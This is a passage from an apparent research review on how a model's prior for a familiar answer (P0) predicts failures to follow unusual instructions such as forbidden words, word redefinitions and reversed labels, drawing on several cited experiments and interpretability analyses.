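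The size of the push seems to depend on how common the task is. Rot-10 is no more complicated than rot-13 but is much rarer on the internet, and GPT-4 sometimes decoded rot-10 messages as famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". It had evidently extracted so little from the input that its output depended almost entirely on the prior. Similarly, its accuracy was 80% when sorting words alphabetically but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order. Unusual instructions are by definition rare in training data, so the push may usually be weak for the prompts discussed here.

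Later models have reduced these effects without clearly eliminating them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. It did much better with rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), though a gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting task harder. Far stronger models have appeared since o1-preview's release in September 2024, so the gap may be much smaller today.

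### A prompt as a mixture of tasks

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, explain the same kind of failure differently. A prompt can suggest more than one task. "Write out the alphabet, skipping the letter D", followed by "A B C", suggests both the requested task and the very common one of reciting the alphabet. They call the unwanted task a distractor and model the output as a product of two distributions:

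p(next token) ∝ p_full(next token)^γ × p_local(next token)^(1−γ)

Here p_full takes the whole prompt into account, p_local follows only the familiar pattern, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the full prompt. In logarithms, the familiar answer's lead becomes a weighted average:

lead = γ × (lead under p_full) + (1 − γ) × (lead under p_local)

Unlike in the simple model, the push now grows with the habit. With γ = 0.5 and a lead of −8 under p_full, a local lead of 6.8 becomes −0.6, which gives an override probability of 0.35. A local lead of 2.3 becomes about −2.9, which gives 0.05. The pushes are −7.4 and about −5.2, so the stronger habit meets a stronger push. But the push grows by only half a nat for each nat of local lead, so the prompt with the larger local lead still has the higher override probability. This ordering holds for any γ below 1, as long as γ and the lead under p_full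 are the same for every prompt.

Nobody can observe p_local directly, so Douglas and colleagues approximate it by deleting the task description and running the same model on the weakened prompt that remains. If "Swap the meaning of lawful and unlawful" comes before "Is fraud lawful?", the weakened prompt is just the question. We measure P0 in essentially the same way, so we can interpret it as an estimate of what the distractor task alone would produce.

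By one definition, a prompt has a strong prior when deleting the task description hardly changes the output distribution. In one example, the prompt lists the letters P to T, with an instruction before the T to skip the second letter from that point, which is U. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, gave "U" a probability of 0.98 with the instruction and 0.99 without it. The instruction lowered the log-odds of "U" by only about 0.7, though rounding makes this figure rough. Removing the letters P to S while keeping the instruction lowered the probability to 0.54, a much larger drop than the instruction had caused.

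Their remedy, prior-aware decoding, measures how much the task description changes each possible token's score, then adds α times that change to the score. Setting α = 1 doubles the instruction's push. In the top row of the first table, this would lower the lead from 1.8 to −3.2 and the override probability from 0.86 to 0.04. They tried the method on 11 models and four sets of tasks, and α = 2 improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations. On a task that required ending an alternating series of A and B with anything except the expected letter, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 3% to 35%. The instruction must therefore have been moving the probabilities in the right direction even when the model almost never followed it.

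The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. On the alternating series, Douglas and colleagues measured how far deleting the instruction moved the output distribution, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The tuned model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 0.75, while the other eight models all scored 0.12 or lower.

### Looking for the prior inside Llama 3

If the familiar answer competes with the correct one and wins, the model might still contain traces of the correct answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in the tuned version of Llama 3 8B as it counted letters, decoded ciphers and formed acronyms. In one case, the model had to shift each letter of "jogjefm" back by one. It worked out all seven letters correctly, which spell "infidel", but then wrote "infield".

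To measure the prior for the cipher task, the researchers told the model to guess the answer before it saw the coded text. They kept the rest of the prompt as close as possible to the real one and gave no hint that the answer was an English word. They used the scores the model then gave to the first tokens of thousands of seven-letter words as the prior. This measure resembles P0, but it removes the input and keeps the instruction, whereas P0 removes the instruction and keeps the input.

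They then asked the real questions and used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer, to rank possible tokens at each layer. For each question and layer, they tested whether this ranking correlated with the prior. Most layers correlated with the prior on either every question or none. This suggests that the prior enters at particular stages of the computation, so other stages could still represent the right answer. The correlation doesn't prove that the layers that track the prior cause the errors.

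Two interventions give better evidence that the model could often have answered correctly. The simpler one added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other briefly trained the model further on the task (fine-tuning), with no answer appearing in both the training and test questions.

| Accuracy | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
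| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| After fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the answers, so the gains in counting and acronyms are hard to explain unless the model already had much of what it needed. The sentence barely helped with ciphers, another sign that the same words can affect different tasks very differently. Steering to reduce the prior's influence did not help.

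Fine-tuning also changed which questions the model got wrong. Before fine-tuning, counting accuracy was high for common numbers such as multiples of ten and zero for most others. Afterwards, those peaks disappeared and accuracy fell as lists got longer, as one would expect if the errors came from the difficulty of counting. The original model's prior had not changed, but after a short round of training it no longer predicted the errors. This is a strong reason to doubt that one P0 will work for every assistant built from the same base.

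### Improbable right answers and probable wrong ones

One objection to using these experiments as evidence about overrides is that most of them test cases where the right answer is improbable, whereas in an override the wrong answer is probable. Either condition can occur without the other. A model that fails to decode a jumbled sentence can spread its errors over thousands of near misses, none of them likely. If an instruction forbids "Poodle" and "Labrador" is almost as common, the wrong answer is probable, but so is a right one.

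In the log-odds model, the familiar answer's lead depends on its own probability, P0, and on the instructed answer's probability. The cipher and counting results mainly concern the instructed answer's probability. The objection is therefore strongest at moderate values of P0, where the two probabilities can vary almost independently. It is much weaker when P0 is near 1. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.99, all the alternatives together have 0.01, so each of them is improbable.

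The "owl" sentences partly answer the objection, because the wrong word in them was the probable one. But "owl" and "own" differ by a single letter, so the coded text itself gives "own" considerable support. An instruction not to use the word "Paris" supports "Paris" only by mentioning it. Farajidizaji and Raina come closer to answering the objection with their reversed labels, where small models gave the standard answer to questions they could otherwise get right. Their result shows that this failure occurs, but not that it becomes more frequent as the familiar answer becomes more probable.

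A deeper difficulty is that the Bayesian argument relies on uncertainty. Probability matters in the cipher task because the model is unsure what the coded message says. "Do not use the word Paris" is easy to understand, and a system certain that the instruction applied would give "Paris" zero probability, however strong the habit. To explain why a model might still write "Paris", we have to assume that it leaves some weight on continuing as if the instruction were absent. The mixture account assumes this, and the "infield" case shows that a model can work out the right answer and still write the familiar one. The argument can't establish whether that weight is similar enough across prompts for P0 to rank them.

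## Tests with forbidden words

Rana's forbidden-word study seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether P0 ranks prompts well enough to be useful. Rana measured P0 for 2,500 prompts, then counted how often the same model gave the familiar answer after being told not to. Both measurements come from one tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the results are only indirect evidence about a base model's P0. The study is also a single-author preprint about a small model from 2024, and nobody appears to have replicated it or published a critique.

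### How the test worked

The prompts fall into five categories: idioms, facts, common sense, creative completions and surreal scenes. They include "Don't count your chickens before they …" (hatch), "The chemical symbol for gold is …" (Au) and "You use scissors to … paper" (cut). Rana tried to cover the whole range of P0, but most prompts fell near one end or the other.

Each instruction had the form "Do not use the word 'hatch' in your answer". The model, still limited to one-word answers, answered each prompt 16 times, giving 40,000 answers. Rana also recorded the greedy answer to each prompt, which was an override for 624 prompts and complied with the instruction for the other 1,876.

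The sampled override rates are not quite the same as P1 because Rana used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach 90% of the probability. The model therefore always produces "hatch" if its P1 is 0.92, and never produces it if some other word has a probability of 0.92.

The one-word limit makes this a harsh test, because hardly any single word other than "Paris" answers the question. "The city on the Seine" would normally be a fine way to avoid "Paris", but here it is too long. Questions with a high P0 tend to have no good second answer. Some of the link between P0 and overrides may therefore come from a lack of alternatives, which would matter much less in an ordinary conversation.

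### Override rates at each level of P0

| P0 (tuned model) | Prompts | Override rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% |

The override rate is eight times as high in the top bin as in the bottom one, but it barely changes between 0.4 and 0.8 before doubling in the top bin. The percentages probably don't apply to larger models, since Farajidizaji and Raina found that the larger models in a newer Qwen series ignored reversed instructions far less often than the small ones.

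Rana fitted a logistic curve to the individual answers:

override rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P0))

The curve gives a failure rate of 6% at a P0 of 0.1, 17% at 0.5, 39% at 0.9 and 45% at 1. By this estimate, forbidding a word works slightly more often than not, even when the model is certain to say it without the instruction.

The contest model in the previous section predicts instead that, with a constant push, the override rate should approach 100% as P0 approaches 1, because the log-odds of P0 grow without limit. Rana's curve uses P0 as a plain probability, so it can't rise above 45%, whatever the data show near P0 = 1. The five bins are too coarse to show which shape is right. The top bin combines prompts at 0.85 with prompts at 0.999, which are 1.7 and 6.9 in log-odds, and the table doesn't show whether the prompts at 0.999 fail more often.

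### Why the fit looks both excellent and poor

The curve accounts for 93% of the variation among the five bin averages (R² = 0.93). For individual answers, the corresponding measure, pseudo-R², is only 0.165.

Pseudo-R² usually measures how much a predictor reduces a forecaster's average penalty. The forecaster gives each answer a probability of being an override, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The average penalty is 0.54 nats per answer for a forecaster who knows only the overall override rate, about 23%, and 0.45 for one who uses the rates in the table. That is a reduction of about 16%, close to Rana's figure.

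The R² is so much higher because averaging removes the differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts with a P0 near 1 always end in an override and the other half never do. Their average is 50%, and a curve that passes through 50% fits that average perfectly, even though 50% is wrong for every one of the prompts. A high R² is also easy to get with only five averages to fit.

The curve is therefore reliable for estimating how many of 10,000 similar prompts will end in an override, but much less useful for deciding whether to flag a particular prompt.

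The table also gives a rough estimate of how well P0 ranks prompts. If prompts in the same bin count as ties, the AUROC for individual answers is about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Excluding the 1,004 prompts with a P0 below 0.2, where the model has almost no habit to override, lowers the AUROC to about 0.63, which is about half the advantage over chance. A test set with many such prompts therefore makes P0 look more useful than it would be to a developer choosing among prompts that all have a fairly predictable answer.

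### Prompts with the same P0 and different outcomes

For the 903 prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the greedy answer complied in 465 cases and was an override in 438. The instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 where the model complied, but by only 0.19 where it did not. Since P0 is between 0.8 and 1, the average P1 must be at most 0.10 in the first group and between 0.61 and 0.81 in the second. The 43.9% in the table is therefore an average over two very different groups, and few prompts may have a risk close to that figure.

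Rana acknowledges that part of the gap in suppression follows from the definition of failure. Suppose a prompt has a P0 of 0.95 and only two possible answers. The greedy answer is the forbidden word whenever P1 is above 0.5, so suppression is below 0.45 in every failure and above 0.45 in every success, no matter what happens inside the model. Comparing prompts with a similar P0 doesn't remove this effect.

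But the definition doesn't explain why the two averages are so far apart. They could have been 0.35 and 0.55, in which case most prompts would have been close calls.

This is the variation in the instruction's push that the contest model showed could be a problem. If "Paris" and "nails" both have a P0 of 0.97, and forbidding them lowers "Paris" to 0.78 but "nails" to 0.07, the pushes are −2.2 and −6.1 nats. The second push is almost three times as strong, but P0 can't be used to tell the two prompts apart.

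### Priming by naming the forbidden word

An instruction that forbids a word can also make that word more likely, because naming the word primes the model to produce it. Rana counts any prompt where P1 is higher than P0 as a case of this priming.

| Effect of the instruction on the forbidden word | Overrides (624 prompts) | Compliant answers (1,876 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised its probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
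| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |

Priming was about twice as common among the prompts that ended in an override as among those that didn't. About 41% of the prompts with priming ended in an override, compared with 22% of the others.

The definition of failure also affects this comparison. If "Nantes" has a P0 of 0.05, the model is unlikely to choose it as its greedy answer unless the instruction raises its probability, so nearly every failure at low P0 will count as priming. The probability of "Paris" has almost no room to rise if its P0 is already 0.99. This is consistent with Rana's finding that priming was the typical failure at low P0. The count of priming failures also includes increases of any size, and some of the smallest may be only numerical noise between runs.

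Failures from priming at low P0 are uncommon in Rana's data, where the override rate is 5.4% when P0 is below 0.2. However, a P0 threshold low enough to catch them would flag almost everything.

Rana suggests forbidding a category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities", but did not test this. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that models complied with positively worded requests for an exact number of words about 49% of the time, and 12 to 31 percentage points less often with versions such as "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words". Length limits are not forbidden words, but the result shows that two instructions with the same meaning can have very different effects, and Rana used only one wording.

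### An explanation that failed its base-rate check

The first version of Rana's paper attributed 87.5% of failures to priming and based this mostly on the model's attention weights. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. In most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received more weight than "do not", which suggested that the model was processing the word but not the prohibition.

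The current version reports that the same pattern occurs in 92.6% of cases where the model complies, compared with 89.6% of failures. The pattern is how this model processes the instruction whether or not it complies, so Rana dropped it as an explanation and kept only the comparison of P1 with P0.

Research on the "white bear" effect supports some caution about priming. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear struggled not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, some base and some tuned, on prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the forbidden word was clearly more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of filler.

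However, both of those measurements come after the word has appeared in the prompt, so they don't show that P1 was higher than P0. That comparison requires a prompt without the word. The measurements do show that the word's probability falls as the instruction gets further back in the text, but this could happen after any recent mention of the word.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for short texts, such as a description of an arctic environment, and varied what the prompt said about white bears. The concept's name appeared in 10.0% of texts when the prompt did not mention it, in 48.3% when the prompt asked for it and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may be partly an artefact, because the researchers excluded texts that broke the rule from their analyses of prohibition. Even so, these results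 show no sign that naming the word backfired.

They also trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal activations. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept much more strongly than one the prompt had not mentioned, though generally less strongly than one the prompt asked for. A model can therefore keep representing a word without saying it. Average attention to the word was slightly lower when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt asked for it, which again gives little support to the idea that a prohibition works by drawing extra attention to the word.

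### Where the two outcomes separate inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at each position separately. Both parts add to a running total called the residual stream, and its final value determines the score of every possible next token. Rana split the forbidden word's score into the contributions of these parts.

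The feed-forward parts raised the score throughout layers 22 to 27, whether or not the model ended up complying. Attention lowered it in the last three layers when the instruction was present. For prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, these are the average contributions at layer 27 under the instruction:

| Outcome | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Override | +12.4 | −0.8 |

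The feed-forward difference is about 2.8, far larger than the attention difference of 0.4. If every other word's score stayed the same, a difference of 2.8 would multiply the forbidden word's odds by about 16.

Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical for the prompts that would later fail and the others. The two groups differed only once the model had read the instruction. This is the clearest evidence in the study that P0 misses something, because P0 comes from the run without the instruction.

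A second experiment used activation patching to test whether the late layers cause the difference. Activation patching means copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Rana ran 250 prompts with the instruction, half of them failures and half successes. In each test, Rana replaced the residual stream after a single layer, at the answer position, with its value from the run without the instruction.

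The replacement changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01 up to layer 17, presumably because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In successes, the probability rose by at most 0.07 when the replacement came after layers 18 to 25, but by 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. Much of the suppression therefore seems to occur in very late layers. In failures, removing the instruction's influence this way made the answers more compliant, lowering the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15 around layer 24.

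That last result applies less widely than it seems to. After layer 27, only the output remains to be computed, so the replacement restores the next-token probability from the run without the instruction. The change therefore equals the suppression for that token. It was negative in these failures, although the average suppression for failures with a high P0 was +0.19. The difference is probably because Rana took 50 prompts from each of the five P0 bins, so failures at low P0, where priming is typical, make up a much larger share of this sample than of the full set.

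Patching confirms that the late layers carry the instruction's effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect is strong for one prompt and weak for another. A more precise measurement of P0 can't explain this either, because P0 leaves out the instruction. The same is true of a base model's P0, though it might rank the prompts somewhat differently. Rana recommends comparing P0 with P1, which does reflect the instruction.

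### Longer answers in the game of Taboo

In Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using the five related words printed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two tuned models on 194 Italian cards. Each model first described the card's word in up to 30 words without being given the forbidden words, then did so again with an instruction to avoid them and any word with the same root.

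The first condition resembles P0, but it records whether any forbidden word appeared in a single greedy description instead of measuring a probability. The table gives the percentage of cards with a violation. "Related form" means that the description contained a word with the same root as a forbidden word but no exact match.

| Model | Exact word, no instruction | Exact word, forbidden | Related form, no instruction | Related form, forbidden |
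|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |

Without the instruction, the models used a forbidden word on about half the cards, so these words were the habitual choice. The instruction nevertheless worked far better than in the top bin of Rana's study. The two studies used different models, but they also used different tasks. There are many more ways to avoid "wool" in a 30-word description of a sheep than to avoid the familiar word in a one-word answer.

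When exact words and related forms are counted together, Gemma and gpt-oss without reasoning used forbidden words at similar rates without the instruction (64% and 70%). With the instruction, however, gpt-oss broke the rule on 25% of cards and Gemma on only 7%. A threshold set on one model could therefore be badly wrong for another, even when their habits are similarly strong. Candussio and colleagues give totals over all cards, which don't show whether the cards that drew forbidden words without the instruction were the same ones that led to violations with it. Their study therefore doesn't test how well P0 ranks prompts. Nobody appears to have replicated it.

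Reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss a great deal, but only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In common software this penalty also covers the prompt, which here listed the forbidden words, so it may have suppressed them directly. The paper's text reports only related forms among the violations in the reasoning runs, but its detailed results include exact matches on 1.0% of cards (two of 194).

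Many tests search only for the exact forbidden word, so they miss related forms. If the word is "cat", a whole-word search misses "cats", and Italian has many more endings than English. Such a test would find 5 violations and miss 9 on Gemma's cards, and would find 31 and miss 17 for gpt-oss without reasoning. The instruction also names only one form, so it may lower the probability of that form more than the others. Human players also used related forms. Of 39 descriptions they improvised, 97.4% passed the looser check, but only 82.1% passed the strict one, which also counts related forms.

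The banned-word score in *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, counts plurals and words with added suffixes. As with synonyms, P0 should include these forms whenever the rule bans them, as in Taboo.

Matching too broadly causes the opposite error. One Taboo card forbids the phrase "per la miseria" (roughly "good grief"). When Candussio and colleagues blocked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word, their software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. It blocked 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions and the start of "larghezza" ("width").

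## Tests with redefined words, contradicting passages and rules that oppose habits

Researchers have also tested several kinds of unusual instruction other than forbidden words, but each study lacks something that Rana's had. Some measure how strongly a model favours the familiar answer but don't count overrides. Others count overrides but record only whether the model has the habit, not how strong it is. *ClashEval* (2024) measures both, but it gives the model a misleading document instead of an instruction.

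### Redefined words

In the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. They do worse when the word and the ink conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue. Wang built a version for language models in which a word's ordinary meaning conflicts with a new definition.

The prompt that redefines "doctor" as "forest" has a counterpart that gives the same definition to a bland word such as "class". Wang compares the same two answers, "forest" and "hospital", after both prompts. The bland word has no strong link to "hospital", so its prompt shows how well the model follows such a definition when no habit gets in the way. Interference is the difference:

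interference = (lead of "forest" over "hospital" in the "class" prompt) − (the same lead in the "doctor" prompt)

In the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the two leads are 16.8 and 8.0 nats, so the interference is 8.8. That is far above the average, but a lead of 8.0 nats still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". The habit reduced the right answer's lead but didn't reverse it. Wang doesn't report how often the familiar word was more probable, so interference can't be converted into an override rate.

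Six of the 11 models are base models, and the other five are tuned versions of models among those six. Wang measured the familiar word's ordinary lead in the same model that then received the definition, so the study never uses a base model's lead to predict what a tuned model does, although its set of models would have allowed that.

### How much a strong habit adds

Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four phrasings on each model, for a total of 7,744 measurements across all models. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. Individual items varied a lot. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, 39% of the measurements showed no interference or the opposite effect.

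Each extra nat of ordinary lead was associated with 0.086 nat more interference. The ordinary leads span more than 20 nats, so interference was about 1.7 nats greater for the strongest habits than for the weakest.

This slope is much smaller than the simplest contest model predicts. If a definition lowered every familiar answer by the same amount, each extra nat of lead would remain and the slope would be about 1. A slope of 0.086 suggests that the definition cancels more than nine-tenths of any extra lead. The stronger habit still ends up slightly ahead, but other differences between prompts can easily reverse the order. For example, presenting the definition as a game rule instead of a technical convention adds 1.4 nats of interference, about the same as adding 16 nats of lead.

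The slope may understate how much of the lead remains. "Hospital" might have a large ordinary lead partly because it is a more common word than "forest". That advantage is also present in the "class" prompt, so it cancels out of the interference, but it would still favor "hospital" when the two words compete.

To test whether something else explains the link, the controlled regression accounts for word frequency, the number of tokens, the phrasing, the kind of redefinition, the model's family and size, whether the model is tuned, and whether the right answer was already more probable than the familiar one without the definition. The estimate rises slightly, to 0.114, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.15. Adding random effects for items and models widens the interval to between 0.01 and 0.21. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

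It also depends on the kind of redefinition:

| Redefinition | Example | Familiar answer | Average interference (nats) | Extra interference per nat of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 0.185 |

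For opposites, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is discouraging, because redefining a word as its opposite is the closest of the four to asking for the reversed label. But Wang asked for "a synonym of" the word in these prompts and "a word related to" it in the others, which could account for some of the difference in slope.

With the other factors held fixed, tuned models showed 0.74 nats less interference than base models. But average interference was higher in the tuned model than in its base for the two smallest pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, and lower for the three larger pairs.

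Wang also cites a result that does involve a base model's preferences. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) found that stronger base-model priors predict failures in a method that adapts a model with a hypernetwork, a second network that generates changes to the model's weights. That method puts new information into the weights, whereas an unusual instruction is text in the prompt, but the result is still a reason to think that a base model's P0 may be informative.

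### Lowering the familiar answer is not enough

Wang then used activation patching on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to find the parts of the computation that could undo the interference. For each redefinition, Wang copied the model's internal state from the bland-word run into the conflict run at the word being defined, the word that defines it, and the word in the final question. This restored an average of 92% to 106% of the lost margin, depending on the model.

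When Wang took the state at the middle position from a different redefinition, the margin got worse in all five models. The familiar answer's score still fell, by 5.3 to 13.7 nats, but the right answer's score fell further, by 7.7 to 16.9 nats.

So an intervention can make the familiar answer much less likely and still leave the model further from the right one. As in the contest model, the outcome depends on two probabilities, and P0 measures only one of them. The experiment is limited because it used only opposites, where the strength of the habit did not predict interference. The substituted state also usually came from an item with a different right answer, so it may have hurt performance by pointing the model to the wrong word.

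### A Stroop task with counted errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a text version of the Stroop task on 54 models with published weights and 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Each trial gave a colour word and, in place of coloured ink, a written colour label. The model had to name the label and ignore the word.

Average accuracy was 92.6% when the word and the label matched and 55.5% when they conflicted. In 37.6% of conflicting trials, the models answered with the word they should have ignored. People did so 4.2% of the time in the study that supplied the human data, although they saw real ink colours and responded under time pressure.

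Unlike interference, these are wrong answers. They look like overrides, but Hou and colleagues did not measure what the models would have said without the instruction to ignore the word. A model may have copied the wrong colour of the two in the prompt. The results also include no P0, so they can't show whether errors were more common where the habit was stronger.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better, reading out the word about 13% of the time, which is 8.9 percentage points more often than people did. Only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. However, the relation between size and interference across all the models was not reliably different from zero, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from size.

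### Passages that contradict the model

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A document may contradict the answer the model would have given without it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether the model's confidence in its own answer predicts which of the two answers it gives.

One study used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. The researchers then changed the answer in the passage by different amounts, multiplying doses by factors between 0.1 and 10 and replacing names with versions that ranged from plausible to silly. For example, "Miami" might become "Fort Lauderdale", the invented "Marisole" or "Miameme".

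One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original passage gave as 30 mg. Without the passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With the passage, it answered 30 mg, and it also adopted the figure from a version altered to 45 mg. When the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

Wu and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave its own answer when it was not shown the passage, which corresponds to P0. They could do this for three tuned models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They sorted the answers into ten bins by probability and fitted a straight line to the rate at which the model adopted the passage's answer. The slope was between −0.1 and −0.45 for every type of question, so the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in probability.

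Across the full scale, that adds up to between 10 and 45 points. The upper figure is close to the rise in overrides that Rana found across the range of P0. But a line fitted to ten averages has the same drawback as Rana's fit to five.

Their probability also differs from P0 because they normalised it for length, and it predicted accuracy poorly. Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 0.73, but only 23% were right.

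### Why a passage is not an instruction

A passage is evidence about the world and can be wrong, so a model that answers 20 mg after reading a passage that gives 300 mg has arguably done the right thing, or at least avoided a dangerous error. But the instruction "Do not use the word Paris" isn't a claim that could be false, so the model's confidence that Paris is the capital, however high, is no reason to write the word.

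A confident answer is more likely to be correct, so a model that weighs evidence sensibly should keep its confident answers more often. The slopes in *ClashEval* may therefore partly reflect good judgement rather than a habit that the model failed to suppress.

The models took some account of which side was right. The six models in the full study kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time when it was wrong and the passage was correct, but between 21% (Llama 3) and 59% (Claude Opus) of the time when it was correct and the passage was wrong.

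Wu and colleagues came close to testing an instruction when they tried three versions of the prompt on GPT-4. The standard prompt asked it to use the passage, and the loose one also invited it to apply its own judgement. The strict prompt told it to answer only from the passage and not to rely on previous knowledge. A model that gives its own answer under the strict prompt has disobeyed, so that answer counts as an override.

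GPT-4 followed the passage more often under the strict prompt than under the loose one, and its own confidence had less effect on whether it did. So the link between P0 and keeping the familiar answer seems to weaken as the prompt becomes stricter. The slopes measured with the standard prompt may overstate how well P0 would predict that a model will ignore an explicit instruction.

### Using the probabilities to choose an answer

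Wu and colleagues also used the probabilities to correct the models' answers. They compared each model's answers with and without the passage and kept the one with the higher average token probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%.

Comparing percentiles instead of raw probabilities raised it further, to 75.4%. An answer's percentile is its rank among all the answers the model gave under the same condition. Probabilities were spread almost evenly without the passage but heavily skewed with it, so a probability of 0.9 corresponded to a different percentile in each condition. Comparing a base model's P0 with a tuned model's may raise the same problem, and using percentiles would be a sensible first fix.

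The correction also made the models wrongly keep their own answers more often. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2.1% to 8.5%, and Llama 3's from 2.1% to 18.8%. That increase may be acceptable when passages are often false, as they were by design here. It would not be acceptable for an unusual instruction, because keeping the familiar answer is then always a failure.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why no fixed rule can settle conflicts between a passage and the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the passage is right depend on how often passages are right in that setting and on the evidence for each side in that case. A rule that always favours the passage therefore does badly where passages are unreliable, and one that always favours the model does badly where they are reliable.

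They tested this by asking the same questions with correct and incorrect context. One method they tried, contrastive decoding, exaggerates the context's effect on the output, much as Douglas and colleagues' prior-aware decoding exaggerates an instruction's effect. An adaptive version exaggerates the effect more when the context has changed the probabilities more.

Pham Van and Tran selected 267 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned the correct answer but was given incorrect context. The model answered wrongly in 20% of them with ordinary decoding, 48% with contrastive decoding and 70% with the adaptive version. When the context was correct, the adaptive version did better than ordinary decoding. Exaggerating the prompt's effect helps only when the prompt should override what the model has learned, which is true of a legitimate instruction but not of every document.

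Like suppression, the adaptive method's weight in their experiment measures how far the prompt moved the model. It is the distance between the next-token probabilities with and without the context. With incorrect context, the weight averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not. The size of the shift therefore did not indicate whether the model's own answer was worth keeping.

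Pham Van and Tran also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that whether a model relies on context or memory depends on how familiar it is with the entity. Familiarity is a property of the entity and can be estimated before anyone writes the passage, which is also the appeal of P0.

### Reversed instructions

The clearest counts of overrides outside Rana's study come from the reversed instructions of Farajidizaji and Raina. They tested five tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the failure rates for the three multiple-choice tests, counting only questions that the model got right under the ordinary instruction:

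| Test | Subject | Smallest model (0.8B) | Largest model (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | Reading comprehension | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 70.6% | 1.4% |

A model that picked one of the four letters at random would choose the correct option 25% of the time. The smallest model chose it far more often than that on all three tests, so it wasn't just confused by the request. The largest chose it far less than 25% of the time, so it must have understood what to avoid.

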